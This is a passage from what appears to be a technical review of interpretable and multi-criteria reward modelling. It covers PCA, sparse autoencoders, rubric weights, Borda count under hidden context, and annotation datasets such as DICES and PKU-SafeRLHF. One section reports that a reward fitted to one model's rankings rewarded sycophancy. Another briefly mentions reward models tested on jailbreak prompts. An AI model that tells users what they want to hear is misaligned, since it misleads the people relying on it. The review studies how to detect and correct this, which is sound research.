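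The components also contain little information about what annotators preferred. Reversing every choice in the dataset would change each z to −z but leave the components unchanged. This is because the method subtracts the average z, and PCA then depends only on products of the entries, which stay the same when every sign flips. The components describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ rather than why people chose one of them. Information about preferences comes from the labelled examples in the last step and, in the first two rows of the table, from the embeddings, which were produced by models already trained on preferences.

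Luo and colleagues offer an approximate argument that preference learning and PCA find the same directions. It leads to the equation cΣw = 2λw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, w is the learned direction and λ is a positive penalty. But their approximation gives c = −1/4, so a nonzero w would require Σ to have a negative eigenvalue. A covariance matrix has none, which leaves w = 0 as the only solution. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results.

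Even when the components capture something people care about, they may not match the annotators' criteria. Suppose responses differ only in harm and falsehood, the two vary equally, and harmful responses are somewhat more likely to be false. PCA then returns "harm plus falsehood" and "harm minus falsehood", however weak the correlation is. This happens because PCA can only return directions at right angles to each other, and the two criteria are not at right angles in these data.

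The published results fit this picture. With the smallest model, one of the 100 heads scored best on both humour (96 percent) and user-friendliness (80 percent), and another scored best on both storytelling and creative language. These scores are far above the roughly 65 percent that the best of 100 randomly guessing heads would reach on about 80 test pairs, so the heads do measure something, but Luo and colleagues did not inspect them individually to find out what.

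### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Because only a few are active at a time, each feature often corresponds to a recognizable topic or style. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model built on such features.

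They first train the autoencoder on 50 million sequences of ordinary text, using the state halfway through a Llama 3 model at the end of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter model this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discard the model's upper half, freeze the autoencoder, and train the lower half and a linear head on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is

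w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its learned weight. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads passages that activate each feature and suggests a description.

This structure doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and a conventional model of the same family scored 71.8. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered the score to 68.4. Developers can also edit the weights. When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of one safety-related feature, the rewards for safe answers to safety prompts rose and other rewards hardly changed.

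The descriptions are less reliable than the scores. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as being about privacy and ethics, but one of the three passages shown for it is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so the feature might partly reward politeness. A developer who raised its weight to make a model more ethical could get more polite closing lines instead.

In SARM, the choices determine the weights, while the features come mostly from ordinary text. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also use the choices to select the features. They compare how often each feature is active in chosen and in rejected responses. They keep the 128 features most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones, then train a small head on these 256 inputs. SparseRM needs less than 1 percent of the trainable parameters of the reward models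 they compared it with, and it had the highest accuracy on a truthfulness dataset.

But they trained a separate model for each dataset, and each dataset covered either truthfulness or safety. Their results therefore don't show whether the method can separate these criteria when one set of labels mixes them. A feature for length or politeness would also pass the selection if the chosen responses happened to be longer or more polite.

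### Attributes fixed in advance

Another option is to name the attributes first and learn only how much each one matters. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 attributes. Nine are aspects of communication, such as humour, directness and verbosity, and ten are basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and tradition.

To obtain scores without human ratings, the method uses a large language model to rewrite Reddit comments at different levels of one attribute while keeping the meaning the same. A small model learns to score formality, for example, from pairs of rewrites in which one version is more formal than the other. A preference model then learns to predict which of two comments received more net votes. It combines the text of a comment with the internal states of the 19 attribute models, and weights each attribute according to the comment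 and its context. During training, the method hides the attribute information increasingly often so that the finished model can work without it.

Across 45 Reddit communities, PrefPalette predicted the preferred comment 84.9 percent of the time. The 46.6 percent improvement over GPT-4o reported in the paper's abstract is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy of 57.9 percent, and GPT-4o had not trained on these votes. A similar model without the attributes reached 83.7 percent. Either the votes contain little information about the attributes, or this model had already learned most of it.

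The weights look plausible. Verbosity matters most in a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm matters most in one devoted to malicious compliance. The weights show only how much the model relies on an attribute, not whether the community likes it. When the researchers checked verbosity directly, its correlation with preference was 0.12 in the history forum and −0.06 in a forum for animated images. The direction is consistent with the model, but both correlations are weak. Human annotators did not directly validate the learned attributes.

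The list also omits factual accuracy, which readers of a history forum presumably value. If accurate answers tend to be long, a model with an attribute for length and none for accuracy will attribute some of accuracy's effect to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that preferences depend on qualities outside their list, including factual correctness. A longer list reduces this problem. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models propose the dimensions and compare options on each one. A separate Bradley–Terry model for each dimension, fitted to those comparisons, then scores every option.

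### Rubrics with learned weights

Gaebler and colleagues use a much longer list. They start from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a document that describes how the models should behave, and proceed in these steps:

1. A language model turns the constitution into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback.
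2. The researchers keep 89 items, mainly those on which the responses in their experiments differ enough to be informative.
3. A second language model scores every candidate response on these items.
4. The same model reads the whole constitution and picks the best response to each prompt, then the best of the rest, until it has ranked them all.
5. A linear model learns the weights from the rankings. It assumes that the probability of picking a response at each step is proportional to e^reward, where the reward is the weighted sum of the rubric scores. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

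The fit uses about 800 rankings from AI models, so the weights describe how these models apply the constitution rather than what people prefer. The same procedure would work with human rankings.

The main advantage is that developers can see what the reward encourages and change it. Gaebler and colleagues raised the weights of four helpfulness items and fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The resulting models were more helpful but more harmful. The researchers could choose a point on this trade-off by varying how much they raised the weights, without collecting new preferences.

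The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The grader scores it by comparing a response with new ones written without the user's opinion in the prompt and checking whether the judgment changes. Sycophancy still got a positive weight in the reward fitted to the rankings by Google's Gemma model. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, the other two models tested.

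The positive weight on sycophancy may have arisen because Gemma ranked responses higher for being sycophantic, or because those responses had some other attractive quality that the rubric missed. Either way, a developer who optimized this reward would encourage sycophancy. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could contain the same incentive, but no list of rubric weights would reveal it.

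Gaebler and colleagues' general remedy is a sign constraint. Desirable behaviours must have weights of zero or more, undesirable ones zero or less, and the rankings determine the sizes. If sycophancy is the only item with the wrong sign, the constrained fit sets its weight to zero. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages sycophancy directly, but other items that go along with agreement can still favour it. To penalise sycophancy, the developer has to choose a negative weight. When the researchers did this, all three fine-tuned models became much less sensitive to whether users said they liked a text.

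Both the constraint and the penalty require knowing which behaviours are bad, which the rankings did not show. This counts against the claim that overall preferences are enough. The rankings supplied a weight for sycophancy, but someone had to consult the constitution to see that the weight had the wrong sign.

A rubric can weight only the criteria it lists, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that training may shift models towards behaviours it omits. The restriction can also be useful. In one experiment, they altered hiring preferences to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based rewards changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits, so fitting its weights could not directly reward stereotypical recommendations.

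### Hidden context and Borda count

Every linear model described so far assumes that one set of weights governs all choices. If the criterion varies between choices and the data don't record it, it is hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves what an ordinary reward model learns from such data.

If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the data are unlimited and the reward model can represent any scores, then the model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. As in Xing's three-answer example, the fit has to match the vote totals, so answers that win more get higher scores.

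Suppose annotators compare three answers to a risky request. They judge by helpfulness in 75 percent of comparisons and by harmlessness in the other 25 percent. They always choose the answer that scores higher on the criterion they are using, and they split ties evenly.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full but dangerous instructions | 3 | −20 | −2.75 | 75% |
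| B: partial, safe instructions | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 56% |
| C: refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19% |

The reward model ranks A first, although A is by far the worst on average. The choices record which answer annotators preferred but not how strongly. If A's harmlessness score were −2 instead of −20, its average would be 1.75, the highest of the three, and annotators would make the same choices. No method could distinguish the two cases from these comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves more generally that no algorithm given only comparisons can always rank answers by their average.

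*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can also differ from majority rule. If annotators judged by helpfulness in only 55 percent of comparisons, A would still beat both B and C with 55 percent of the votes. But B beats C so often that B's Borda count would be 61 percent, and the reward model would rank B first.

This gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If half of those who judge by helpfulness claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 47.5 percent and A would win.

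The reward model does rank answers by their average if the hidden context only adds random variation that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them. And if one answer is preferred to another in every context, the reward model also ranks it higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to learn safety preferences that a whole crowd shares. The theorem describes an ideal limit. In practice, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and have to generalize between prompts, which obscures the rule they follow.

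A developer could accept all this and still define the goal as the ranking that annotators' choices imply. But the choices in the example imply at least two rankings, one by Borda count and one by majority. Training with the standard loss selects one of them, and the developer gets no sign that there was a decision to make.

### Detecting hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes reward models that output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

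Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some contexts favour and others reject should get a large s. The share of variation that the visible text explains is

r² = (variance of μ) / (variance of μ + average of s²),

so a low r² suggests that something missing from the data influenced the choices.

The paper tests this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions, but a low r² on its own is weak evidence of mixing, since 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness alone in the other. A developer with only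 the combined dataset would have no single-objective r² for comparison.

The range of scores is useful even without a diagnosis. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25 percent of cases. The second version did so in 32 percent of cases when it ranked answers by their mean score, but in only 13 percent when it ranked them by a very low percentile of their scores, which penalizes answers that score well on one objective and terribly on another. The second version's accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

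These models detect disagreement but don't identify the criteria behind it. They also treat the scores of the two answers as independent, although an annotator applies the same criterion to both. *MiCRo* (2025) drops this assumption and fits several Bradley–Terry models, each with a probability that depends on the prompt. This can separate groups of judgments that follow different rankings, but the developer still has to work out which criterion each group reflects. For criteria known in advance, probing tests such as those in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) and models trained on separate human ratings can help. Both need labels for the individual criteria, which the overall choices don't supply.

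## The view that annotators should judge every criterion on a fixed list

The direct way to get a label for each criterion is to ask annotators for one. If they must say both whether a response is harmful and whether it is false, no recording rule can drop either answer. In the running example, the log would list the 100 responses with both faults separately from those with only one.

### What each format identifies

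The table shows how an annotator might judge the aspirin answer in four formats, with rudeness as a third criterion.

| Format | Possible entry | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer per criterion | Harmful yes, false yes, rude no | How often each combination of faults occurs | How serious each fault is |
| Rating per criterion | Harmlessness 0 of 4, truthfulness 1, politeness 4 | The size of each fault as well | Whether annotators use the scale in the same way |
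| Preference per criterion | Answer B is safer and more truthful, equally polite | Differences between answers on each criterion | Whether either answer is acceptable |
| Tick all reasons that apply | Harmful, false | That the ticked reasons apply | Whether an unticked reason is absent or just not mentioned |

With yes/no questions, there are as many possible records as combinations of faults, which a log with one reason per rejection can't offer.

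An analyst can also correct the answers for known error rates. Suppose annotators notice 80 percent of false responses and wrongly call 5 percent of true ones false. If they answer "false" for 35 percent of responses, the actual share of false responses, F, satisfies 0.35 = 0.8F + 0.05(1 − F), so F is 40 percent. To use the same correction for harmful and harmless responses, the analyst must assume that annotators notice falsehood equally often in both. An annotator who has already found a reason to reject a response may check its facts less carefully, and the answers would then contain a milder version of the harm-first bias.

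If annotators give a preference on each criterion, a developer can fit one Bradley–Terry model per criterion. The rotation ambiguity that Drago and colleagues found can't arise, because every comparison names its criterion. However, the safer answer in a pair may still be dangerous.

To estimate the weights of the criteria, a developer still needs an overall judgment as well.

### Datasets with separate judgments

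*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is an early large example of this approach. It uses conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the smaller of its two sets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings from 104 of these people. The questions covered 16 safety criteria in five groups: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and could choose "other" for concerns outside the list.

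Each "yes" is a reason the rater considers the conversation unsafe. A fixed rule then labels the conversation unsafe if there is any "yes", and unsure if there is an "unsure" but no "yes". About 60 percent of the ratings were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

With so many raters per conversation, a developer can count how many found the same response both harmful and false, which helps with a problem that the correction for harm-first logs couldn't solve.

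Under the rule for the verdict, a longer list makes false alarms more likely. If raters mistakenly answered "yes" to 1 percent of questions, independently of each other, 16 questions would make 15 percent of safe conversations look unsafe. The answers also record what raters perceive, which may differ from what an expert would find. In 30 percent of the conversations, a safety expert's verdict was "unsafe" while most raters considered the conversation safe.

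Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, combine several formats. Annotators working with an AI system judged 265,000 pairs of prompts and answers against 19 harm categories and graded the unsafe ones by severity:

- Minor harm is short-term, and individuals recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention.
- Severe harm often targets groups and requires a national or international response.

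The dataset also contains 166,800 preference labels. Some record separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and others record a single preference that weighs the two. When one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, the single preference shows which quality the annotator put first.

The category labels also show which harms occur together, information that a log with one reason per response lacks. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, while most other pairs have low or negative correlations. These figures partly reflect the researchers' decision to generate prompts for each category separately.

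The original HelpSteer dataset had ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* instead collects an overall preference and a justification of 10 to 50 words from each of three to five annotators. The researchers keep the three preferences that agree most and discard the example if even these differ by more than two points. Annotators can disagree because they are careless or because they weigh the criteria differently, and the filter removes both kinds of disagreement.

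Its programming examples show how an overall preference can obscure judgments of correctness. The guidelines asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these examples scored 54.8 percent on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test of whether models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model trained only on the science and mathematics examples scored 66.7 percent. The researchers suspect the first model scored lower because only correctness matters in the test. If annotators had rated correctness separately, a developer could have trained a model on those ratings alone.

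### Training on separate judgments

In the simplest method, a reward model learns to predict each rating. Ratings preserve information that comparisons lose, because a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used this method to build ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs trained on ratings from eight datasets. A second network uses the prompt to weight each output, so that safety can count more for a risky request than for a mathematics problem.

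Most of ArmoRM's training examples have ratings for only a few of its 19 outputs. Training skips the missing ratings instead of treating them as negative.

Ji and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness preferences and a cost model on the harmlessness preferences. The harmlessness preferences determine only differences in cost, so the training also uses the safety labels to push the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. When people graded the safety of answers on a separate scale, the boundary between safe and unsafe grades was close to a cost of zero.

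They then train the language model to be helpful while limiting harm. Averaged over three models, the version trained on separate preferences beat the original in 87.5 percent of comparisons on helpfulness and 91.0 percent on harmlessness, compared with 82.7 and 87.2 percent for the version trained on a single preference. But the two versions were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels.

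**Joint training.** Ratings on several criteria are scarcer than comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore train one model on both. Write f for the list of numbers with which the model represents a prompt and an answer. One head, with weights w, outputs a preference score, and another, with weights vₖ, predicts the rating on each criterion. The loss is

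−log σ(w · (f(chosen) − f(rejected))) + sum of (vₖ · f(response) − rating k)².

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets. They affect each other because both heads use the same f.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, once both heads have converged,

average predicted rating ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants and c is not negative. They conclude that a high preference score guarantees a reasonable average rating. The proof assumes that preferences and average ratings are positively related, which is plausible, and that the numbers in f are bounded. But if f is bounded, so are both scores, and an inequality of this form then holds for any c if ε is large enough. The guarantee is therefore useful only when ε is small. It also concerns an average, which can hide a serious fault: ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 average 3.2 even if the zero is for truthfulness.

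According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both heads when there is enough data. The idea is that comparisons and ratings both measure the same underlying parameters. This may fail if predicting the ratings requires different features from predicting the preferences.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of comparisons, then used these models to optimize a small language model on prompts from another collection. They kept only rated answers that were also in the comparison data, so the joint model was trained on extra labels but no extra text. A larger reward model, trained on data from the same source as those prompts, scored the results.

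The joint model outperformed all the alternatives, in reinforcement learning and at picking the best of up to 405 answers. Using only its preference head worked about as well as averaging both heads, which suggests that the ratings had improved f itself. Combining two separately trained models did worse than the ordinary reward model at picking the best answer. The judge was a reward model with a single score, so the experiment shows that overall rewards improved, but not that the model learned each criterion correctly.

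### Reason tags in robot navigation

Ticking reasons is quicker than rating every criterion. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulator where a robot drives to a goal around obstacles. For 350 queries, a person watched two clips, chose the better one and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learns from the loss

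preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularization.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the regularization penalizes rewards that are large or change abruptly between steps. The reason loss is the same assume-negative loss as before, which adds −log p for each ticked tag and −log(1 − p) for each unticked one, where p is the probability the model assigns to the tag for the preferred clip.

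An unticked tag counts as absent, so the model underestimates any reason that people often forget to tick. The tags also depend on both clips, but the model predicts them from the preferred clip alone. A smooth clip may be tagged as smooth when the alternative is jerky but not when the alternative is equally smooth. The model therefore learns how often people mention smoothness rather than how smooth the clip is. Asking for a yes or no on every tag would prevent forgotten ticks, and rating each clip separately would remove the dependence on the alternative.

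Adding the learned human reward to the simulator's own reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 percent. This result compares training with and without human feedback, so it doesn't measure the effect of the tags. A separate experiment measures that effect at two weights for the human reward.

| Training of the human reward | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Blind rating, weight 0.1 | Blind rating, weight 0.2 |
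|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularization | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The blind ratings show how often three annotators preferred the robot's path without knowing which method produced it. The tags clearly help when there is no regularization. But regularization alone does better than tags alone in every column, and adding tags to it improves only one of the four results. With so few queries, the tags may have helped mainly by stabilizing training, as regularization does, rather than by supplying information about people's reasons.

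### Choosing which criterion to ask about

Annotators may not need to judge every criterion for every response. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) use the reward model to select which criteria annotators judge. The model is a concept bottleneck, which means it bases its final prediction only on scores for concepts that people can understand. It scores ten concepts, including correctness, honesty and safety, and the reward is a sum of these scores, weighted according to the prompt.

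The best strategy for choosing a question is expected information gain:

uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

(The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign.) Suppose several plausible versions of the model all give a 50 percent chance that answer A is more honest than B. The average prediction is then as uncertain as the individual ones, so the gain is zero and a label wouldn't help to decide between the versions. If half of them give 95 percent and the other half 5 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the gain is about 0.71 bits, and a label would help to show which half is right.

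Laguna and colleagues found that this strategy improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random questions did. Choosing the concept with the most uncertain score made little difference. All the strategies predicted overall preferences about equally well, so the benefit was a more accurate explanation of the reward rather than a better ranking. The labels came from GPT-4o, and human annotators might be less consistent.

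### When judging every criterion saves samples

Separate judgments can also reduce the number of responses needed to find out which of two models is better. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate by how much. They assume that every sample of a model's output yields a score on each of M criteria, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The number of samples needed for an error probability δ is roughly T × log(1/δ) when δ is small. For two models,

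T = 8 / (distance)²,

where the distance is how far the true score differences are from the nearest ones that would change the answer.

Suppose one model is 0.5 points better than another on each of four criteria. If the goal is to find every model that no other model beats on all criteria, T is 8 / 0.5² = 32 when each sample is scored on all four criteria, but 128 when each is scored on only one. The developer has to confirm all four differences because reversing any of them would change the answer. If harm has absolute priority, T is 32 in both cases, since the developer can use every sample to measure harm. Xue and colleagues prove that scoring all M criteria always reduces T by a factor between 1 and M.

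For a weighted sum of the criteria, the same kind of calculation gives a reduction by a factor of (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). With two criteria, the reduction is twofold if they have equal weight and 1.8-fold if one has twice the weight of the other.

These figures count responses, not judgments. In the best case, collecting four scores per response cuts the number of responses to a quarter but leaves the number of scores unchanged. The annotator still saves reading time. If it takes 90 seconds to read a response and 10 to judge one criterion, four judgments take 130 seconds on a single response but 400 seconds when spread across four.

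Xue and colleagues also compare how many samples it takes to find the best model on all criteria with how many it takes on the single criterion where the models differ most. For two equally weighted criteria with differences of 1 and 1, using both takes half as many samples. With differences of 1 and 0.2 it takes about 1.4 times as many, and with 1 and −0.8 it takes 50 times as many, because the differences nearly cancel. In tests based on GPT-4's ratings of four language models on five criteria, most comparisons that used weighted sums were harder than the easiest single-criterion comparison. Including more criteria in the comparison therefore usually makes the best model harder to find, although collecting more scores per response makes any given comparison easier, or at least no harder.

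### Faults outside the list

Nobody can list every fault in advance. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 19 categories may not cover every harm and that fields such as medicine and law have their own risks.

A partial solution is to ask for the verdict independently of the list. If annotators reject a response after answering "no" to every question, the list probably lacks a criterion, and their comments may suggest what it is. This check doesn't work in DICES, where the answers determine the verdict and only the "other" option can reveal a gap. It also can't reveal faults that annotators overlook, and a long list may draw their attention away from anything not on it. When developers add a criterion, older responses have no labels for it, so training has to skip the missing labels, as ArmoRM's does.

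### Ratings that bleed into one another

An annotator who likes a response may rate it highly on every criterion. The ratings then look like separate judgments but largely repeat one overall impression. This would weaken the case for separate judgments, including the savings that Xue and colleagues calculate assuming independent noise. If the errors in four scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of those scores is only as accurate as the average of 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent scores.

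Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 outputs correlate strongly with verbosity, which is some evidence of this problem. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each output, choosing the multiple that makes the remaining correlation zero on a reference dataset. This stops the combined reward from favouring length on that dataset, but it may also remove a real relationship. If longer answers are more often correct because they show their working, their adjusted correctness scores will be too low.

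Ratings of different criteria can correlate without influencing one another. Good answers may be good in several ways, and some of ArmoRM's outputs measure nearly the same thing. Its 19 outputs include two ratings of helpfulness and four overall scores, which the researchers kept separate because different judges had used different guidelines. A better test than correlation would use pairs of answers that independent annotators rate differently on one criterion and equally on the rest. If the truthfulness output changed when only the answer's length changed, it would not be measuring truthfulness alone.

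Specific questions may reduce the problem, because an annotator can more easily confuse "helpful" with "coherent" than "animal abuse" with "cybercrime". The low correlations between most of Ji and colleagues' categories are consistent with this, but they could also result from the separately generated prompts.

### Cost

In DICES, raters took a median of two minutes to answer all the questions about one conversation. At that rate, the 36,400 ratings that Aroyo and colleagues kept took about 1,200 hours, for only 350 conversations. Most of that time comes from having 104 raters per conversation, and a developer doesn't need that many to record every criterion.

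Joint training can reduce the number of ratings required. The larger of Zhang and colleagues' models matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 20,000 rated examples instead of 585,000. But it was based on a newer language model, so the labels may not account for all of the reduction.

Some questions need very few complete labels. In the earlier example with two worlds, 40 percent of rejected responses have both faults in world 1 and none do in world 2. If a developer asks annotators to judge both criteria for 20 randomly chosen rejections, the chance in world 1 that none of them has both faults is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Twenty complete labels are therefore enough to show whether there is a large overlap that the log doesn't record, though training a model to recognize falsehood in harmful responses would take many more.

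## The view that annotators should give reasons in their own words or answer targeted questions

A designer who writes a list of criteria has to guess what annotators will care about. Torne and colleagues avoided this in one robot experiment by letting people name the criteria themselves as they compared pairs of videos of a robot moving toast onto a plate. Across 295 pairs, people used 41 different labels. One criterion was hygiene, because the robot sometimes picked up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula. A designer thinking about speed and success could easily have left out hygiene.

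Many of the 41 labels probably overlap, since one person may write "speed" where another writes "efficient". A reward model trained on such labels has to handle different wordings.

### Freeform Preference Learning

Torne and colleagues call their method Freeform Preference Learning. An annotator watches two attempts at a task and says which is better on each criterion. For each pair, the loss is

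sum over the named criteria of −log σ(r(better attempt | criterion) − r(worse attempt | criterion)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss applied separately to each criterion. A single vision-language model computes all the rewards from the video and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", so what it learns from one wording can carry over to a similar one. A criterion that nobody names adds no term to the loss, whereas an unticked reason tag counts as the absence of that reason.

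Annotators can also call two attempts equal on a criterion, but training drops these labels. Suppose 60 percent of annotators find two attempts equally careful, 30 percent prefer the first and 10 percent prefer the second. Without the ties, the first attempt wins 75 percent of the comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. Counting each tie as half a win for each attempt would reduce the difference to 0.4.

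The policy, the model that controls the robot, learns to imitate each recorded attempt given that attempt's scores on all the selected criteria. To get good behaviour, the developer then asks for high scores, for example by writing "speed: 1.2" in the prompt, which means 1.2 standard deviations above average.

The table shows success rates on the four real-robot tasks, with 20 attempts per task for each method. Filtered imitation copies the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

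| Task | Filtered imitation | Overall preferences, same pairs | Overall preferences, more labels | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the right bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

The paper reports an improvement of 38 percentage points, the difference between the averages for freeform preferences and filtered imitation. Its abstract attributes this figure to all six tasks, but it comes from these four tasks. On a simulated task of rearranging objects, the method succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for overall preferences with an equal number of labels, a difference within the margin of error.

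**The effect of extra labels.** Annotators who judge five criteria provide five labels per pair, so the method could have performed better simply because it had more data. Torne and colleagues checked this by collecting more overall preferences for one of the baselines. For the table task, they collected 1,625 to match five labels on each of 325 pairs. The baseline's average success rate rose only from 33 to 34 percent. They did not fully match the number of labels for the shorts because it would have cost too much, but the extra labels probably explain little of the gain.

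The way the policy was trained may explain more of the gain. In the simulated tasks, one baseline used the same multi-criterion reward model but averaged its scores and trained the policy by weighted regression instead. It succeeded in only 18 percent of the rearrangement attempts. No baseline combines averaged scores with the original policy training, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from a better reward and how much from giving the policy several scores instead of one.

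**The effect of letting annotators name criteria.** The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for three of the four real tasks, and annotators named their own only in the toast task. Most of the results therefore support judging criteria separately, which can also be done with a fixed list. The paper reports that annotators' criteria changed as the robot improved at folding shorts, from whether it made each fold to wrinkles and alignment. But that task had predefined criteria, so annotators were probably shifting their attention within the list.

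In another simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The initial demonstrations included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The freeform policy succeeded in every trial and took 35 percent less time than a policy trained on an equal number of overall preferences. With separate scores, a developer can ask for "right peg" and "fast" together even though no demonstration had both. This experiment used two fixed criteria with a separate output for each, so it doesn't test letting annotators name their own criteria either.

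Annotators watched each pair of videos only once, so collecting a freeform label took little more than half as long as collecting an overall preference. At that rate, five labels would take about 2.7 times as long as one overall preference.

### Criteria written for each comparison

Written criteria need checking. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons between AI outputs, including text, images and audio. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria, and all three then judged every pair by its criterion. The researchers discarded 23 percent of the examples because the criterion was invalid, then 15 percent because the preferences conflicted. If the second figure applies to the remaining examples, about 65 percent were kept.

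The conflicts show that naming the criterion doesn't remove all disagreement. Two people can both judge by "clarity" and still choose different answers.

Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model that reads the criterion together with the responses. Its training data contained 248,000 ordinary preferences and 69,000 with a criterion written by GPT-4o. The criterion could favour either response, so the model had to use it to predict the label. The model's accuracy on the benchmark, with ties allowed, was 65.4 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for a model trained without the 69,000 examples. The improvement was 20 points for text answers to text prompts, but the model trained without these examples did slightly better on generated images.

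### Written rationales

Instead of naming a criterion first, an annotator can choose an answer and then explain the choice. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added such explanations to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The loss becomes

DPO loss − γ × log P(rationale | prompt, responses and choice),

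where γ sets the weight of the rationale. The language model learns to produce the preferred answer and also to explain why it is better.

In one dataset, a model trained on about 9,000 ordinary comparisons beat its untrained starting point roughly 60 percent of the time, and the win rate then levelled off. With rationales, 3,000 comparisons were enough to reach that rate. Models trained on 3,000 comparisons with rationales also beat a model trained on 11,000 without them in more than 57 percent of cases, as judged by GPT-4o.

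These rationales came from a language model that explained why the chosen response was better. They contain no information about the annotator's reasons beyond the choice itself, so the experiment provides no evidence that rationales recover missing criteria. The explanations may have helped the trained model generalize from the choices, or they may have changed its style. Its answers on this dataset were less than a fifth as long as those of the ordinary DPO model, and Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned concision.

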